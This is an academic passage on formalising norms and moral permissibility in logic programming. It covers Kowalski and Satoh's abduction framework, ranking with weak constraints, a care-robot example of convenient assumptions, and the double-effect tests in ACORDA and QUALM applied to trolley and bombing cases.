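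However, their encoding does not imply the general ban, O ¬fingers, because "fingers" is true in one of the best models. It implies only that fingers are forbidden unless there is an exception. If there is no asparagus, the programmer can delete it from the possible assumptions. The empty model is then the only best one, and O ¬fingers follows. Parent recovers the general ban without deleting anything. He ranks situations separately by how normal and how good they are, and he compares goodness only among the most normal ones. If a dinner normally has no asparagus, fingers are forbidden at a normal dinner.

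An exception is easy to confuse with a contrary-to-duty obligation, such as a killer's duty to kill gently, because in both cases a specific norm requires something that a general norm forbids. Parent gives a test for telling them apart. A specific norm overrides a general one when the agent can't satisfy both, the specific norm applies in a narrower range of cases, and the agent could still satisfy the general norm when the specific norm's condition holds. The asparagus rule passes, because a guest with asparagus could still use a fork. The rule about killing gently fails the last requirement, because nobody can kill and comply with the ban on killing. The ban therefore stays in force, and the killer violates it. Kowalski and Satoh leave this distinction to the programmer, who has to decide which goals get an exception condition.

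Some exceptions permit an action without requiring it. Suppose a guest with asparagus may use fingers but doesn't have to. Kowalski and Satoh replace the goal "asparagus → fingers" with "asparagus → ¬sanction". Three models are now best: the empty model, {asparagus, exception, fingers}, and {asparagus, exception}, in which the guest has permission but uses a fork. As with the authorised vehicles in the park, the general ban still needs its exception condition. Without it, adding the permission would rule out every model that contains both asparagus and fingers, even though a guest could break the ban before.

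Exceptions can also affect fallback duties. In another standard puzzle, a cottage ought to have no fence, any fence ought to be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) encodes this puzzle in answer set programming. They read the white-paint rule as limiting the damage done by a forbidden fence, so a permitted fence by the sea can be any colour. To get this result, they have to attach the seaside exception to the paint rule as well as the fence rule. In a long rulebook, a programmer would have to trace every exception through the duties that depend on it.

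### When neither norm outranks the other

Sartre's young man ought to join the Resistance and ought to stay with his mother, and neither duty is an exception to the other. With descriptive names for the sanctions, Kowalski and Satoh's framework is:

```
P = { }
G = { join ∨ not_joined,  stay ∨ mother_left,
      ¬(join ∧ stay) }
A = { join, stay, not_joined, mother_left }
M < M′ if M contains more sanctions than M′
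```

Five of the sixteen possible sets of assumptions satisfy the goals. A set is minimal if no smaller set inside it also satisfies them.

| Assumptions | Sanctions | Minimal? | Best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {join, mother_left} | 1 | yes | yes |
| {stay, not_joined} | 1 | yes | yes |
| {not_joined, mother_left} | 2 | yes | no |
| {join, not_joined, mother_left} | 2 | no | no |
| {stay, not_joined, mother_left} | 2 | no | no |

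In the third set the young man does neither, and the ordering rules it out. The last two sets each include a sanction for a duty he has fulfilled. "Join or stay" is true in both of the best models, so the framework implies O(join ∨ stay), but it implies neither O join nor O stay. He must therefore do one or the other, and he may choose which.

By the same definition, the framework also implies O(not_joined ∨ mother_left), an obligation either not to join or to leave the mother. No norm requires this, but it follows because every best model contains one of the two failures. This is another reason not to read the implied obligations as a list of instructions.

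In the basic form of an earlier approach, which Bas van Fraassen proposed and Horty developed, a statement is obligatory if it follows from some consistent selection of the agent's duties. The young man then has an obligation to join and an obligation to stay, but no obligation to do both. Logicians call this reading credulous. The sceptical reading, which counts something as obligatory only if it holds in every best model, is useful for deciding what to do. The mother, however, might say that her son had a duty to stay even if he was right to go, which is closer to the credulous reading. In Kowalski and Satoh's model, the atom mother_left records the basis for that complaint.

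Counting sanctions makes the young man's options equal rather than incomparable, so one more minor violation can decide between them. Suppose that staying at home would also mean failing to return a book to a friend in the Resistance. Staying now incurs two sanctions and joining only one, so the framework implies O join. Under Parent's ranking of goodness, one situation is at least as good as another only if every norm violated in it is also violated in the other. The violations involved in staying and in joining don't overlap, so neither option is better, with or without the book. But this method also can't rank a scratched car against a broken leg, and a machine that has to act will often need more guidance.

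### Ranking rules, fallbacks and breaches

Horty's theory has a set of facts, a set of default rules and a partial order that ranks those rules. A default rule supports its conclusion unless something defeats it, and a higher-ranked rule with an incompatible conclusion can do so. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses this theory in a design for a learning agent, which looks for a set of rules that it can accept together.

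Priorities between rules matter only when the rules conflict. In a longer version of the asparagus example, diners also ought to put a napkin on their lap. The rule for asparagus overrides the ban on eating with fingers, but the napkin duty still applies. In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty also lets the priorities depend on the situation. He derives them by default reasoning, so a program can contain reasons for ranking one rule above another.

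In *Logic of Violations*, Governatori and Rotolo (2006) rank the alternatives to a single duty. They write a ⊗ b ⊗ c when a is obligatory, b is obligatory if a fails, and c is obligatory if b fails too. The operator ⊗ preserves this order, which is lost in ordinary logic because "a, or if not a then b" is equivalent to "a or b". Their logic also has a rule for combining norms from different parts of a code. If one clause of a lease requires rent by the first of the month and another requires a surcharge from tenants who miss that date, the rule combines them into rent ⊗ surcharge.

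Under the operator ⊗, a fallback that nobody could fulfil adds nothing to a duty. If the fallback is to violate the duty, as in a ⊗ ¬a, the norm requires nothing, because any behaviour satisfies it. Governatori and Rotolo also count two opposed norms that can apply in the same situation as conflicting only if neither has a fallback. On this view, if Sartre's young man could make up for leaving his mother by finding someone to care for her, his two duties would no longer conflict. He still could not use the list to decide whether to leave her, because it ranks only the alternatives to one duty and does not compare breaches of unrelated duties.

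When norms conflict, a designer can rank them strictly or give them weights. Answer set programming supports both through weak constraints, which an answer set may violate for a penalty. Each weak constraint has a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight of violations at the highest level, then uses each lower level in turn only to break remaining ties.

Hatschka and colleagues apply this to a dilemma from Plato, in which a woman has an obligation to meet a friend for dinner but has to take her child to hospital. They put helping the child at level 3 and the dinner at level 2, and the solver returns a single answer set, in which she helps the child. Their encoding requires an agent to perform every action that the answer set makes obligatory, so the answer set must also state that meeting the friend is not obligatory. The breach therefore appears only in the penalty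 the solver computes, whereas a sanction atom would have identified it explicitly.

Ranks and weights can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose an agent can prevent a harm only by breaching the privacy of several people, once each. If harm strictly outranks privacy, the agent prevents the harm regardless of how many people's privacy it breaches. If instead the harm has weight 10, each breach has weight 1, and the agent minimizes the total weight, it allows the harm when preventing it would take more than ten breaches.

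| People whose privacy the agent would breach | Choice under weights | Choice under strict ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | prevent the harm | prevent the harm |
| 10 | either | prevent the harm |
| 11 | allow the harm | prevent the harm |
| 1,000 | allow the harm | prevent the harm |

With weights, eleven breaches of privacy add up to 11 and outweigh the harm. With strict ranks, the options already differ at the higher level, so the number of privacy breaches doesn't matter. An agent with strict ranks would publish a whole hospital's records to prevent one bruise, if a bruise counts as harm, while an agent with weights would let somebody come to harm to spare enough people a minor intrusion. Hatschka and colleagues recommend strict ranks where one duty simply matters more, and use weights where several lesser duties may together equal or outweigh a greater one, for example three duties of weight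 1 against one of weight 3.

Weights can imitate strict ranks if the designer knows how many breaches are possible. On a ward with 50 patients and at most one privacy breach for each, giving harm a weight of 51 and each breach a weight of 1 ensures that harm outweighs all the breaches combined. With 51 patients the two can tie, and with 52 the breaches can outweigh the harm, so someone has to raise the weight on harm if the ward grows beyond 50 patients.

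Hatschka and colleagues also give a procedure for turning pairwise priorities into levels. Level 1 holds a general preference against unnecessary obligations, so the procedure starts by assigning level 2 to every duty that outranks no other. It then sets those duties aside, assigns level 3 to the duties that outrank none of the rest, and continues upwards. This can rank duties that the designer never compared. For example, an agent may have duties to be punctual, to dress properly and not to injure anyone. If the designer specifies only that punctuality outranks dress, the duties to dress properly and not to injure anyone both get level 2 and punctuality gets level 3, so the agent will injure someone to avoid being late.

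Levels are also a poor substitute for exceptions. Suppose a programmer omits the exception from the asparagus example and puts the asparagus rule on a higher level than the ban on fingers. A guest who eats asparagus with the fingers still violates the ban, while a guest without asparagus violates nothing, so guests again have a reason to avoid asparagus. To prevent this, Parent does not count a norm as violated when a more specific norm overrides it. In Plato's dilemma, however, missing the dinner should count as a violation, because the woman broke an obligation and owes her friend an apology, even though she was right to miss it.

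### The convenient assumption

So far the agent has known the facts, or at least has not had to guess them. An invented example shows what can go wrong when it does. A care robot calls to a patient through her bedroom door and gets no answer. She has asked for privacy. She may be asleep, or she may have collapsed. If she has collapsed, she is in danger, and danger requires an alert to the staff. An alert breaches her privacy, but leaving a danger unanswered is the worse breach. In Kowalski and Satoh's framework, the example might look like this:

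```
P = { no_answer if asleep,   no_answer if collapsed,
      danger if collapsed,   privacy_breach if alert }
G = { no_answer,
      danger → (alert ∨ unanswered_danger) }
A = { asleep, collapsed, alert, unanswered_danger }
```

The ordering prefers models without a breach. Models with only privacy_breach come next, and models with unanswered_danger come last. Three minimal sets of assumptions explain the silence and satisfy the other goal:

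| Assumptions | Breach |
|---|---|
| {asleep} | none |
| {collapsed, alert} | privacy_breach |
| {collapsed, unanswered_danger} | unanswered_danger |

The only best solution is {asleep}, so the robot assumes that the patient is asleep and does nothing. It has no evidence for this assumption, which is chosen only because it breaks no norm. The result is the same at midnight and at noon. By the definition of an implied obligation, the framework also implies O asleep, which means that the patient has a duty to be asleep.

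A different ranking would not help. If the robot uses weights, the designer can raise the weight of an unanswered danger from 10 to a million without changing the decision, because a model in which the patient is asleep contains no danger. Adding norms to protect collapsed patients would not help either, because the robot would avoid breaching those too by assuming that she is asleep.

The problem comes from choosing the explanation and the action together. Both "asleep" and "alert" are possible assumptions, and models are ranked only by their breaches. The assumption of a gentle killing in Forrester's paradox has the same cause. Kowalski and Satoh's separate examples of the smoke and the threat would have the same problem if they were combined. If dealing with a fire counts against a model at all, the model that explains the smoke as a prank ranks higher. Engesser and Ciabattoni observe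 that nobody has yet combined logic-programming approaches to norms with reasoning about beliefs, and this gap matters in the case of the care robot.

One remedy is to choose the explanation on the evidence before considering any norms. The robot would run the abductive search twice. In the first search, the only goal is to explain the silence, the possible assumptions are asleep and collapsed, and the ordering ranks explanations by plausibility. The most plausible explanation then becomes a fact in the program. In the second search, the possible assumptions are alert and unanswered_danger, and the ordering ranks breaches. If the evidence pointed to a collapse, the robot can no longer assume asleep instead, and the best solution is {alert}.

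Other logics already have the components needed for this. *Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities* (2016) mentions earlier work that used priorities between rules to model how an agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires override one another. A designer could give beliefs the highest priority, so that no duty can change what the agent believes. Parent's separate rankings of normality and goodness would serve the same purpose. Suppose a silent patient is normally asleep, but one who falls silent after a loud thud has normally collapsed. The more specific expectation takes precedence in Parent's ranking of normality, so after a thud followed by silence, the robot would compare its options only in situations where the patient has collapsed.

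The robot can also look for more evidence. Kowalski and Satoh suggest this for the smoke example, since a hypothesis is better the more observations it explains. The robot might knock, or read a pressure sensor in the bed. But if it opens the door or switches on a camera, it breaches the patient's privacy to find out whether a breach is necessary. Norms also apply to gathering evidence, so the robot can't always do the two searches separately.

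A more serious weakness is that settling on one explanation discards the others. Suppose that on 100 silent nights the patient is asleep on 95 and on the floor on five. Sleep is the most plausible explanation, so the robot treats it as a fact and ignores the possibility that she is on the floor.

The alternative is to act on every explanation that the evidence has not yet excluded. The system adds each available action to the program, together with each remaining explanation in turn, and judges the action by its worst result:

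| Action | If she is asleep | If she has collapsed | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert the staff | privacy_breach | privacy_breach | privacy_breach |
| Do nothing | none | unanswered_danger | unanswered_danger |

The robot now alerts the staff. Engesser and Ciabattoni's car follows the same worst-case rule when it decides not to move right because there may be a cyclist. The rule protects the patient, but it makes the robot send an alert whenever she naps and doesn't answer, which leaves her little of the privacy she asked for. It also gives a far-fetched explanation as much influence as a likely one, so a designer who adopts it has to say how much evidence is enough to exclude an explanation.

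Probabilities let the robot consider a possible collapse without always raising an alert. Kowalski and Satoh mention decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected consequences, as an ideal for judging practical methods. If the chance of a collapse is 5% and the weights are 10 for an unanswered danger and 1 for a breach of privacy, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.5 and an alert has a loss of 1, so the robot stays quiet. If an unanswered danger has weight 100, doing nothing has an expected loss of 5, and the robot raises the alert. The weight now affects the choice because the possible collapse stays in the calculation. Strict ranks don't combine well with probabilities, because any chance of the worse breach, however small, would outweigh the certainty of the lesser one, and the robot would again raise an alert for every nap.

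### Who sets the ranking

Kowalski and Satoh leave the choice of preference ordering open, so their definitions work equally well with a ranking chosen by a hospital, a manufacturer or a thief. When one norm is an exception to another, the text of the rules often justifies preferring the exception, since whoever wrote it presumably meant it to apply despite the general rule. Neither privacy nor rescue is an exception to the other, so someone has to decide which matters more. Hatschka and colleagues likewise leave it to the designer to specify the relative importance of duties.

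A fixed ranking can obscure the decision about which norm takes priority, because the result depends on how the designer classifies each norm. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for running agents built on language models, with a method for resolving conflicts between norms that draws on Becker's book *A New Stoicism*. Each norm has one of three strengths (required, ought or indifferent) and a place on a fixed scale. Ethical norms are at 6000, legal norms at 5000, physical safety at 3500 and etiquette at 1000. Suppose the care robot used this scale and both its norms had the same strength. If the designer classified the patient's privacy as a legal matter and the danger as one of physical safety, privacy would take priority and the robot would leave her on the floor. If the designer classified the duty to rescue her as ethical, the robot would raise the alert. Either classification is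 defensible. The method is deterministic, so the same classifications always produce the same decision, but that is no reason to think the decision is right.

The people who might set the ranking also have different stakes in it. A hospital may face a lawsuit over an unanswered danger, while the patient loses privacy. She may have known the risk when she asked to be left alone, but the example ranks the unanswered danger as worse with no input from her.

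Horty's variable priorities would let a program include such considerations. One rule might rank rescue above privacy by default, and a stronger rule might reverse that ranking for a patient who has refused rescue in writing. Someone who disagreed with the robot could then challenge the reason for the ranking as well as the ranking itself. But the rules that set priorities also need to be ranked, and the final ranking will depend on somebody's judgement about whose refusal counts.

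## Judging whether an action is morally permissible

Sanctions and weights rank outcomes by the norms that each one breaks. Many people think it also matters how a harm comes about. The usual examples are the trolley cases, which go back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the Bystander case, someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the Footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to shove a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Either action kills one person and saves five, so a program that only counts deaths must treat them alike, but most people don't. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) found that 89% of respondents accepted turning the trolley in a version of the first case, and 11% accepted shoving the man in the second.

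The doctrine of double effect offers an explanation. As Pereira and Saptawijaya put it in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, harming someone is permissible if the harm is a foreseen consequence of an act that leads to a greater good, and impermissible if the harm is an intended means to that good. The death on the side track is a side effect, because turning the trolley would save the five even if the track were empty. The man on the bridge is a means, because his body stops the trolley. A program that applies the doctrine therefore has to represent how a harm is connected to the goal. Pereira and Saptawijaya do this in two systems, ACORDA, which Pereira developed earlier with G. Lopes, and QUALM, which the two of them developed later.

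### Removing options before ranking them

ACORDA treats the available decisions as abducibles and computes a stable model for each, including its consequences. Integrity constraints then remove the forbidden decisions, and a ranking by consequences chooses among the rest. A version of the Footbridge case shows both stages at work. Ian stands on the bridge beside a man called John and a heavy rock. He can shove either of them or just watch. In simplified form, the rules are:

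```
on_track(X) if shove(X).
stops_trolley(X) if on_track(X) and heavy(X).
deaths(1) if on_track(X) and human(X).
deaths(0) if on_track(X) and inanimate(X).
saved_by_intentional_killing(N)
    if stops_trolley(X) and human(X) and deaths(N).
saved_otherwise(N)
    if stops_trolley(X) and inanimate(X) and deaths(N).
five_die if watch.
false if saved_by_intentional_killing(N).
```

| Decision | Deaths | After the constraint | After the ranking |
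|---|---|---|---|
| Shove John | 1 | removed | |
| Watch | 5 | kept | removed |
| Shove the rock | 0 | kept | chosen |

The order of the stages matters when there is no rock. Ranking by deaths alone would then favor shoving John, since one death is better than five. But the constraint has already removed that option, so only watching is left, and the same would be true with a thousand people on the track. As with any hard constraint, the method fails if every option breaks it. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this by making watching always available and never counting it as an intentional killing.

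The ranking also contains an implicit moral assumption that ties should always favour doing nothing, because it removes any action that would kill at least as many people as watching would.

In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira compare the two stages to a theory in moral psychology. In that theory, people reject using a person as a means through a quick emotional response, and they use slower reasoning to work out which action does the most good. This is only an analogy, but it describes the stages' different roles well.

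The weak point is the label "intentional killing". In the Footbridge program, a rule applies the label whenever the object that stops the trolley is human. In the Bystander program, the corresponding rule labels the death as unintentional, and the computer does not work out whether the death is a means or a side effect. Saptawijaya and Pereira acknowledge that the definition of intentional killing depends on the rules of each case and on the doctrine the programmer wants to uphold, so the programmer makes the difficult judgement before the program runs.

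The ranking also had to change from case to case. In another version, either John or the rock is beside Ian, but the program does not specify which. The ordinary ranking would compare the model in which Ian watches with John beside him to the model in which he shoves the rock, even though he has no rock to shove when John is there. It would discard the first model because more people die in it. Ian, like the care robot, would in effect make the convenient assumption, here that the rock is beside him. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this with a special ranking that discards only the model in which Ian watches although the rock is within reach.

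### A counterfactual in three steps

QUALM replaces the label with a test of whether a counterfactual is true. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different, in this case "if the harm had not occurred, the goal would not have been achieved". If this is true, the goal depended on the harm, and the action is impermissible. Otherwise, the harm was a side effect, and the action is permissible.

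Pereira and Saptawijaya adapt a method for evaluating counterfactuals from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, leaving out his probabilities. They illustrate it with a forest fire. Lightning has struck a dry forest, the forest has burnt, and somebody says that it would not have burnt without the lightning. The program is:

```
fire if barbecue and dry_leaves.
fire if not barbecue and lightning and dry_leaves.
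lightning if storm.
dry_leaves.
```

1. Abduce the background. The computer looks for assumptions that explain the lightning and the fire. One solution is that there was a storm and no barbecue. The computer adds it to the program and keeps it fixed.
2. Intervene. The computer adds the condition "not make_not(lightning)" to the rule that concludes lightning, and then adds the fact make_not(lightning). This blocks the rule and makes lightning false.
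3. Predict. The computer works out the well-founded model of the changed program. There is no lightning and no barbecue, so there is no fire, and the counterfactual is true.

If the premise of a counterfactual is that something happened, the computer adds a rule that makes the premise true. In the third step, it also checks that the changed program satisfies every integrity constraint.

The intervention makes lightning false but leaves the storm in place. Deleting the storm would also remove the lightning, but it would change the past more than necessary and remove the storm's other effects. The intervention cuts the link between an event and its causes, so any difference in the outcome must come from the event itself.

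The observations have a second explanation, in which there was both a storm and a barbecue. Under that explanation, the forest would have burned even without lightning, so the counterfactual is false. The answer can therefore depend on which explanation the system selects. Pereira and Saptawijaya note that a cautious system could accept the counterfactual only if it holds under every explanation.

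### Terror bombing and tactical bombing

Pereira and Saptawijaya apply the test to a standard pair of military examples. A terror bomber attacks civilians so that the frightened enemy will end the war. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, which will also end the war, and foresees that the same number of civilians nearby will die. Double effect forbids the first raid and permits the second. The program for terror bombing is a single chain:

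```
end_war if terrorize_enemy.
terrorize_enemy if kill_civilian.
kill_civilian if bomb_civilian.
bomb_civilian if terror_bombing.
```

The observations are that civilians died and the war ended, and their only explanation is terror_bombing. The intervention blocks the third rule. The fourth rule still makes bomb_civilian true, but kill_civilian no longer follows from it. Without kill_civilian the second rule doesn't apply, so the enemy is not terrorised. The first rule then doesn't apply either, so the war does not end. The counterfactual "if no civilians had died, the war would not have ended" is therefore true, which means the deaths were a means to ending the war and the raid is impermissible.

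In the program for tactical bombing, the deaths are on a separate branch:

```
end_war if bomb_military.
bomb_military if tactical_bombing.
kill_civilian if tactical_bombing.
```

The observations are the same, and the only explanation is tactical_bombing. This time the intervention blocks the last rule. The second rule still makes bomb_military true, and the war still ends under the first rule. The counterfactual is false, so the deaths were a side effect, and the raid is permissible.

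This improves on ACORDA because no rule in either program contains the word "intentional" or a verdict. The computer derives the difference from the causal structure.

### Redrawing the causes

The programmer still has to supply that structure, and small choices can decide the verdict. Suppose somebody describes the terror raid slightly differently. What frightens the enemy is the sight of its cities under attack, whether or not anyone dies. Only the second rule changes:

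```
end_war if terrorize_enemy.
terrorize_enemy if bomb_civilian.
kill_civilian if bomb_civilian.
bomb_civilian if terror_bombing.
```

The intervention blocks the rule for kill_civilian as before. But bomb_civilian is still true, so the enemy is terrorised and the war ends. The counterfactual is now false, so terror bombing counts as permissible, even though the aircraft, bombs, targets and purpose are the same.

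Neither program is obviously wrong about how terror works, so an air force that wanted permission could submit the one that permits the bombing. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because it concerns how close a harm has to be to the means before it counts as part of the means. A reviewer could restore the original verdict by testing a different harm, since "If nobody had bombed civilians, the war would not have ended" is true in both programs. But the reviewer would then have to decide which events count as harms in their own right, and QUALM provides no guidance on that.

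The redrawn program suggests that the counterfactual test, like an integrity constraint, works only if the programmer has represented the situation in enough detail. Pereira and Saptawijaya think the test does not need such detail, which is partly why they prefer counterfactuals to integrity constraints.

A second sufficient cause can also defeat the test, as the barbecue did in the forest example. Suppose a commander orders a terror raid together with a strike on a military target that would have ended the war by itself. The war would still have ended without the civilian deaths, so the counterfactual is false and the deaths count as a side effect. The test then permits the terror raid because it was unnecessary, when being unnecessary should surely count against it.

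Integrity constraints cause a different problem. A programmer might add the constraint that nobody can bomb the military target without killing civilians. The intervention in the tactical case then violates the constraint, because it keeps the bombing and removes the deaths. Pereira and Saptawijaya warn that interventions can do this and that the system may have to revise its background assumptions in response. But the obvious revision is to drop the raid. The war then continues and the counterfactual comes out true, so tactical bombing becomes impermissible and the test no longer draws the distinction it was meant to draw, even though the added constraint is true.

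### The parts of the doctrine that the test leaves out

Even with an agreed causal structure, the counterfactual test covers only part of double effect. The definition Pereira and Saptawijaya use for ACORDA also requires a greater good, which QUALM's test does not check for. QUALM's test permits the tactical raid whether it kills ten civilians or ten thousand, because the program contains no numbers. ACORDA's ranking compares deaths, so a designer could use QUALM's test to remove options and a ranking like ACORDA's to choose among the rest.

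Traditional statements of the doctrine also require that the act not be wrong in itself and that the agent not intend the harm. The counterfactual test checks neither condition. A pilot who bombs a factory because he hates the people who live beside it passes the test, since their deaths do nothing to end the war.

Whether the pilot is a counterexample depends on what determines permissibility. In *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira report the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's argument that permissibility depends on the considerations for and against an action, including any that justify an exception to a general principle. Scanlon argues that intention only seems to decide permissibility, and that it matters for the separate question of whether the agent decided in the right way. On this view the raid is permissible, but the pilot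 deserves criticism for his reasons. Scanlon allows that intention can affect permissibility in some cases, such as threats, discrimination, failed attempts, and acts that belong to a larger impermissible plan. QUALM's bombing examples start from the observation that the war ended, so they do not cover a terror bomber whose plan fails.

### The Loop case

In the Loop case, the side track curves back to the main track, so that diverting the trolley would not save the five by itself. A heavy man is on the side track, and his body will stop the trolley. Pereira and Saptawijaya note that most moral philosophers think diverting is permissible, which is awkward for double effect. Their program, with longer names, is:

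```
save if hit.
hit if trolley_on_side and man_on_side.
trolley_on_side if divert.
man_on_side.
```

The trolley hit the man and the five survived, and the only explanation for these observations is that the trolley was diverted. The intervention makes "hit" false, which makes "save" false too. The five therefore survive only because the trolley hits the man, so the doctrine of double effect forbids diverting it.

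The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to accommodate this case. She distinguishes between acting in order to bring about a harm, which is impermissible, and acting because the harm will occur, which may be permissible. Someone who diverts the trolley can count on the man's body to stop it without aiming to hit him.

QUALM represents the distinction with two more counterfactuals. The first, "If the man had not been on the side track, the trolley would not have hit him", is true. The second, "If nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him", is not true, because the program contains no push and he was on the track anyway. Since no deliberate action put him there, Pereira and Saptawijaya conclude that triple effect permits the diversion. In the Loop-Push case, by contrast, the side track is empty until the agent pushes a man onto it. The program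 replaces the fact man_on_side with the rule "man_on_side if push", where push is an abducible. The counterfactual about pushing is then true, and both doctrines forbid the plan.

| Case | Double effect | Triple effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | impermissible | permissible |
| Loop-Push | impermissible | impermissible |

These verdicts match what Pereira and Saptawijaya wanted, but the test differs from Kamm's idea. Her distinction concerns the agent's reasons, whereas QUALM checks who put the man on the track. One agent may divert the trolley in order to hit the man and another because it will hit him, yet both have the same program and get the same verdict. The test also depends on the programmer's list of possible actions. If the agent had lured the man onto the track and the program left this out, the man's presence would again be a plain fact, and triple effect would permit the diversion.

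### What the survey supports

Pereira and Saptawijaya support the permissive verdict on the Loop case by citing the survey by Hauser and colleagues, in which 56% of respondents accepted the diversion. The survey ran on a public website from September 2003 to January 2004. The analysis included about 5,000 volunteers from 120 countries, though most were American. Each volunteer read three dilemmas and one control story, drawn at random from a pool of 19 scenarios, and judged whether an action was permissible. Hauser and colleagues excluded anyone who accepted a death in the control story when there was an alternative with no drawbacks. They compared only each person's first answer, so that earlier dilemmas could not influence it.

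The Loop case has a matching story. In both, the agent throws a switch, and a heavy object on the looping track slows the train. In the Loop case, the agent is Ned and the heavy object is a man. In the other story, the agent is Oscar and the man is standing in front of the heavy object, so his death does nothing to help the five people. In 2,612 first answers, respondents accepted Ned's action 56% of the time and Oscar's 72% of the time, each with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

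Hauser and colleagues treat the 16-point gap as evidence that people use double effect, because the two stories differ only in whether the death is a means. Pereira and Saptawijaya cite the 56% in support of triple effect. The data are consistent with both readings, so they don't establish either one. If everybody applied double effect strictly, nobody would accept Ned's action, and if everybody applied triple effect, there would be no reason for the gap. Some respondents may have followed double effect, others triple effect, and many neither.

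The respondents could seldom explain their answers. Only 5.8% of those who saw both stories in one session judged them differently, so Hauser and colleagues wrote to people who had seen just one and asked them about the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 accepted Oscar's action but not Ned's. The researchers set aside blank answers and answers that added assumptions to the story. Only three of the remaining 23 explanations identified any factual difference between the cases. QUALM can output the principle behind its verdict, which most of these people could not do, but that doesn't show that it reasons as they did.

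The comparison is even weaker because the two systems are meant to reach opposite verdicts on the Loop case. For ACORDA, Pereira and Saptawijaya used a summary by the legal scholar John Mikhail that lists the case as impermissible, and they report that the system's results agree with most people's judgements. QUALM can return a verdict of permissible, and they cite a majority for that as well. A programmer can evidently fit either result, so agreement with a survey shows that the language is flexible but is little evidence of whether the doctrine is right.

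A later and much larger study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), collected answers from 70,000 participants to three dilemmas, including the Loop case. The order of acceptability was the same in every country, but the level of acceptance varied considerably. In a case as close as 56%, the majority view could therefore differ between countries, so a designer who wanted a machine to follow public opinion would first have to choose which public to follow.

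Pereira and Saptawijaya aim to show that logic programs can express such moral views. They say that they neither defend the moral principles nor try to resolve the dilemmas. They ran all their examples in QUALM, including one in which fog hides the loop until after the agent has diverted the trolley. But the examples and their expected answers come from the literature. Pereira and Saptawijaya suggest working with cognitive scientists on a more systematic evaluation with human subjects, to find out which counterfactuals people consider when they judge an action.

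### Several moral theories on one lie

A designer who doesn't want to commit to one doctrine can have a program apply several. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) does this for lies, using answer set programming. Its example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939), set in the Spanish Civil War. Falangist soldiers question Pablo Ibbieta about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house. In the paper's simplified version, he first says Ramon is in Madrid, which is false. When the soldiers press him, he says Ramon is in the cemetery. He thinks this is false too, but Ramon has moved there, and the soldiers find and kill him.

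The framework stores Pablo's beliefs separately from the facts and applies the same causal rules to both, which gives the consequences he expects and the actual ones. A statement is honest if its content is among Pablo's beliefs and true if it is among the facts. The Madrid and cemetery answers are therefore both dishonest, but only the Madrid answer is false. The framework treats anything missing from Pablo's beliefs as something he believes to be false, so it would also classify a person who spoke with no opinion either way as dishonest.

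Icard and colleagues then judge Pablo's action by three families of moral theory. Deontologism, modelled on Kant, has two absolute rules, against enabling a killing and against dishonesty. Principialism, as they call it, follows Kant's opponent Benjamin Constant, who thought that honesty was a duty with exceptions. In one version, Pablo may lie to somebody whose murderous intent makes them undeserving of the truth. In the other, he may lie if he expects the truth to have worse consequences. Consequentialism permits only the decisions with the best total utility, counting each killing as −4 and each lesser harm as −3. One version uses the expected consequences and the other the actual ones.

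| Theory | "Madrid" | "Cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Deontologism | impermissible | impermissible |
| Principialism, undeserving listener | permissible | permissible |
| Principialism, truth has worse consequences | permissible | permissible |
| Consequentialism, expected | permissible if he then escapes | impermissible |
| Consequentialism, actual | permissible | impermissible |

The expected verdicts follow from the total for each answer. Pablo thinks that if he names the family's house, the soldiers will kill Ramon, for a total of −4. If he names the cemetery, he expects them to find nobody and harm him for lying, for a total of −3. If he names Madrid, he expects to escape while they search, so nobody suffers and the total is 0.

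That calculation compares complete decisions. When Icard and colleagues judge each statement separately and assume that Pablo has no better alternative, such as silence or escape, expected consequentialism permits the cemetery lie as well. The two evaluations use the same theory and utilities but different lists of alternatives. The verdict under deontologism also depends on the list. If Pablo cannot stay silent, deontologism forbids everything he could say, because naming the house would enable a killing and the other answers are lies. Adding silence to the list gives him an option that breaks neither rule.

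Judging an action by its actual consequences also gives odd results. If Pablo had meant to betray Ramon and named the family's house, the soldiers would have found nobody there. Under the framework, that outcome is beneficial, so Pablo's mistake would have made the betrayal permissible.

Icard and colleagues also change the story without changing the rules. In one variant, a friend asks Pablo where Ramon is. The friend is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon. When the designer removes the fact that the listener is a murderer, the two versions of principialism disagree. The first forbids the lie because the friend still deserves the truth, while the second permits it because the truth would still get Ramon killed. In the other variant, the designer adds the fact that the soldiers find Madrid credible. Expected consequentialism then distinguishes the two lies, as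 Icard and colleagues say, but it already did so in the original story, because the new fact changes what happens and not what Pablo believes.

Given the facts and the encoded theories, side-by-side verdicts show where the theories agree, and a variant of the case can identify the fact that a disagreement depends on. In the case of the friend, the theories disagree about whether somebody with a private motive to kill has lost the right to the truth. People can argue about that more productively than about lying in general. Icard and colleagues say, however, that the framework does not settle the controversy between Kant and Constant.

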